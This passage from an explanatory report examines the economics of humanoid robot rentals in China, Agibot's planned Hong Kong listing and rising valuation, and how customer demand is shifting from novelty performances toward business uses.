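Robots have become cheaper too. A G1 bought in October 2026 for 85,000 yuan, with the same rent and costs, needs 43 days of rental to earn back its price. An A3 bought at the directory price of 45,000 dollars and rented for 7,500 yuan needs 47 days, so the newer, more expensive robot is about as good an investment if it finds as many customers.

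An owner with four bookings a month would need almost 11 months to reach those 43 days. If the rent also fell steadily from 3,000 to 1,500 yuan over a year, 48 bookings would bring in 60,000 yuan after costs, and the owner would still be 25,000 yuan short. At a rent of 1,000 yuan, the robot would never pay for itself. The owner could sell it, but its resale value falls as new robots get cheaper.

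Accidents add to the costs. A rental dealer in Shandong told Caijing that contracts rarely specify who is liable, and that rental firms usually accept full responsibility to keep the customer. Insurance can cover some of the cost. In April 2026 a state-owned insurer paid 5,976.87 yuan, about two days' rent for a G1, on a claim for a Qingtian Rent robot that had toppled over. It was the first claim of its kind in China.

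The consultancy iiMedia predicts that China's robot rental market will pass 10 billion yuan in 2026, ten times its size in 2025. That looks far too high for humanoids alone. At 3,000 yuan a day, reaching 10 billion yuan would take 3.3 million rental days. Even if all 51,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 were for rent in China, each would have to be rented for 65 days in 2026, and many reached their buyers only that summer. The prediction makes more sense if it includes other robots and long factory leases.

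Robot rents in Europe, the United States and other foreign markets were more than six times the Chinese level, according to Qingtian Rent's data from April. Robots are scarcer there, but transport, customs, insurance and engineers also cost more, so the owner does not keep the whole difference. A touring show could still find its best customers outside China.

### The Hong Kong listing

Agibot was already planning to go public before the gala. Reuters reported in 2025 that the company wanted to list in Hong Kong the following year at a value of 40 to 50 billion Hong Kong dollars, or about 35 to 43 billion yuan. Chan (2026) cited that report in *Chinese robot maker AgiBot pursues Hong Kong IPO, hiring three sponsors* and added that Agibot had changed its legal form in 2025, which companies must do before they go public. Chan's sources said Agibot had hired Citic Securities, China International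 Capital Corporation and Morgan Stanley as sponsors by 22 July 2026.

The formal process began a few days later. Gasgoo reported that the shares might start trading as early as August, but they did not. Instead, Agibot kept raising money privately:

| Date | Reported value of the company |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 billion yuan |
| July 2026 | 35–43 billion yuan (hoped for at the listing) |
| October 2026 | About 50 billion yuan |
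| December 2026 | Over 60 billion yuan |

The October figure comes from TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026). At the time, the company was seeking 1 to 1.5 billion yuan. It raised several billion, according to TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026). The new shareholders include China's National AI Fund.

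This money has probably delayed the listing. Hong Kong's rules require 120 days between such a funding round and the first day of trading, unless the exchange grants an exemption. If the round closed in early December, trading could start around early April 2027. As of early December, Agibot had not announced a filing date or how much it wanted to raise.

Agibot's valuation has roughly quadrupled since 2025, from 15 billion yuan to 60 billion, but growth in sales can account for almost all of the increase without crediting the gala. The earlier valuation was about 14 times the company's 2025 revenue. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, revenue for the year will be about 4 billion yuan, and the current valuation is 15 times that.

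Unitree's successful stock market debut in Shanghai on 19 August may also have helped, although Xinhua reported that its shares fell back considerably within days. Agibot's October and December valuations both came after investors had seen what the public would pay for a rival's shares.

Even so, a show can be worth its cost to a company that is about to sell shares. If Agibot sold a 10% stake at a valuation of 50 billion yuan, it would raise 5 billion, and publicity that lifted the price by only 2% would bring in another 100 million, about what a place at CCTV's gala reportedly cost. Agibot might stage a gala for this reason, but nobody could confirm that it worked, because so small an effect couldn't be separated from everything else that changes the price.

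If entertainment made up 26% of Agibot's revenue, as it did for the whole industry in 2025, it would bring in about 1 billion yuan a year. That is one-sixtieth of the company's value, so investors must expect much larger markets. China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) reports Omdia's forecast that companies will ship 2.6 million humanoids in 2035, 200 times as many as in 2025.

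### After the novelty

Rental firms have noticed customers becoming harder to impress. One told China Securities Journal that clients who used to rent one or two robots now rent ten or even twenty, because they want a group performance. People still stop to film the robots, but the attraction is weaker than it was a year ago. The firm compared the trend to drone shows, which boomed at first and then became ordinary.

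Wang Haobo, co-founder of a company that stages robot performances, said its monthly orders were still increasing as prices fell. Cheaper robots have brought in customers who could not have afforded them in 2025. Lower prices put income at risk, because a firm that charges half as much needs twice as many bookings to earn the same amount, and it must pay for more staff and transport to handle them.

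Wang's customers have also begun to ask for robots that do more than perform. One festival's organizers wanted robots to hand farm produce to the front row. Another customer asked for a wardrobe with robotic arms to recognize and fold clothes, which Wang considered a job for a manufacturer. A tourist site has robots pulling rickshaws. Ai Lin's customers still mostly want robots to draw a crowd, and Ai calls today's humanoids "basically oversized toys" because they cannot operate on their own.

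Qingtian Rent describes the change as a move from robots that people watch to robots that work for people. In January, by Caijing's account, short rentals made up over 95% of demand, mostly for company parties, commercial events and tourism. In October, China Securities Journal reported the following mix of orders on the platform:

- entertainment performances, 27%
- commercial marketing, 25%
- service businesses, 24%
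- education and tourism, 14%
- light industry, 10%

The platform counted 62% of orders as regular business use, but it is unclear how it reached that figure. All the categories except entertainment add up to 73%, and excluding marketing as well leaves 48%. It is doubtful whether marketing counts as regular business use. From 28 to 30 September, Agibot's X2 robots attracted customers and helped with sales in 100 shops of the cookware brand ASD (爱仕达). A shop that hires a robot for three days to bring people in is still paying for novelty, even if the robot recommends products instead of performing.

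Theme parks are more promising because much of their audience changes every day, so the same show can run for years and still be new to many visitors. The comparison with drones also suggests that robot performances will continue after the novelty fades, supporting a modest entertainment business with lower prices and thinner profits.

Long-term demand in parks and shops will depend more on whether customers renew their contracts than on how many robots Agibot ships. By early December, the robots at Chimelong had been working for only about ten weeks.
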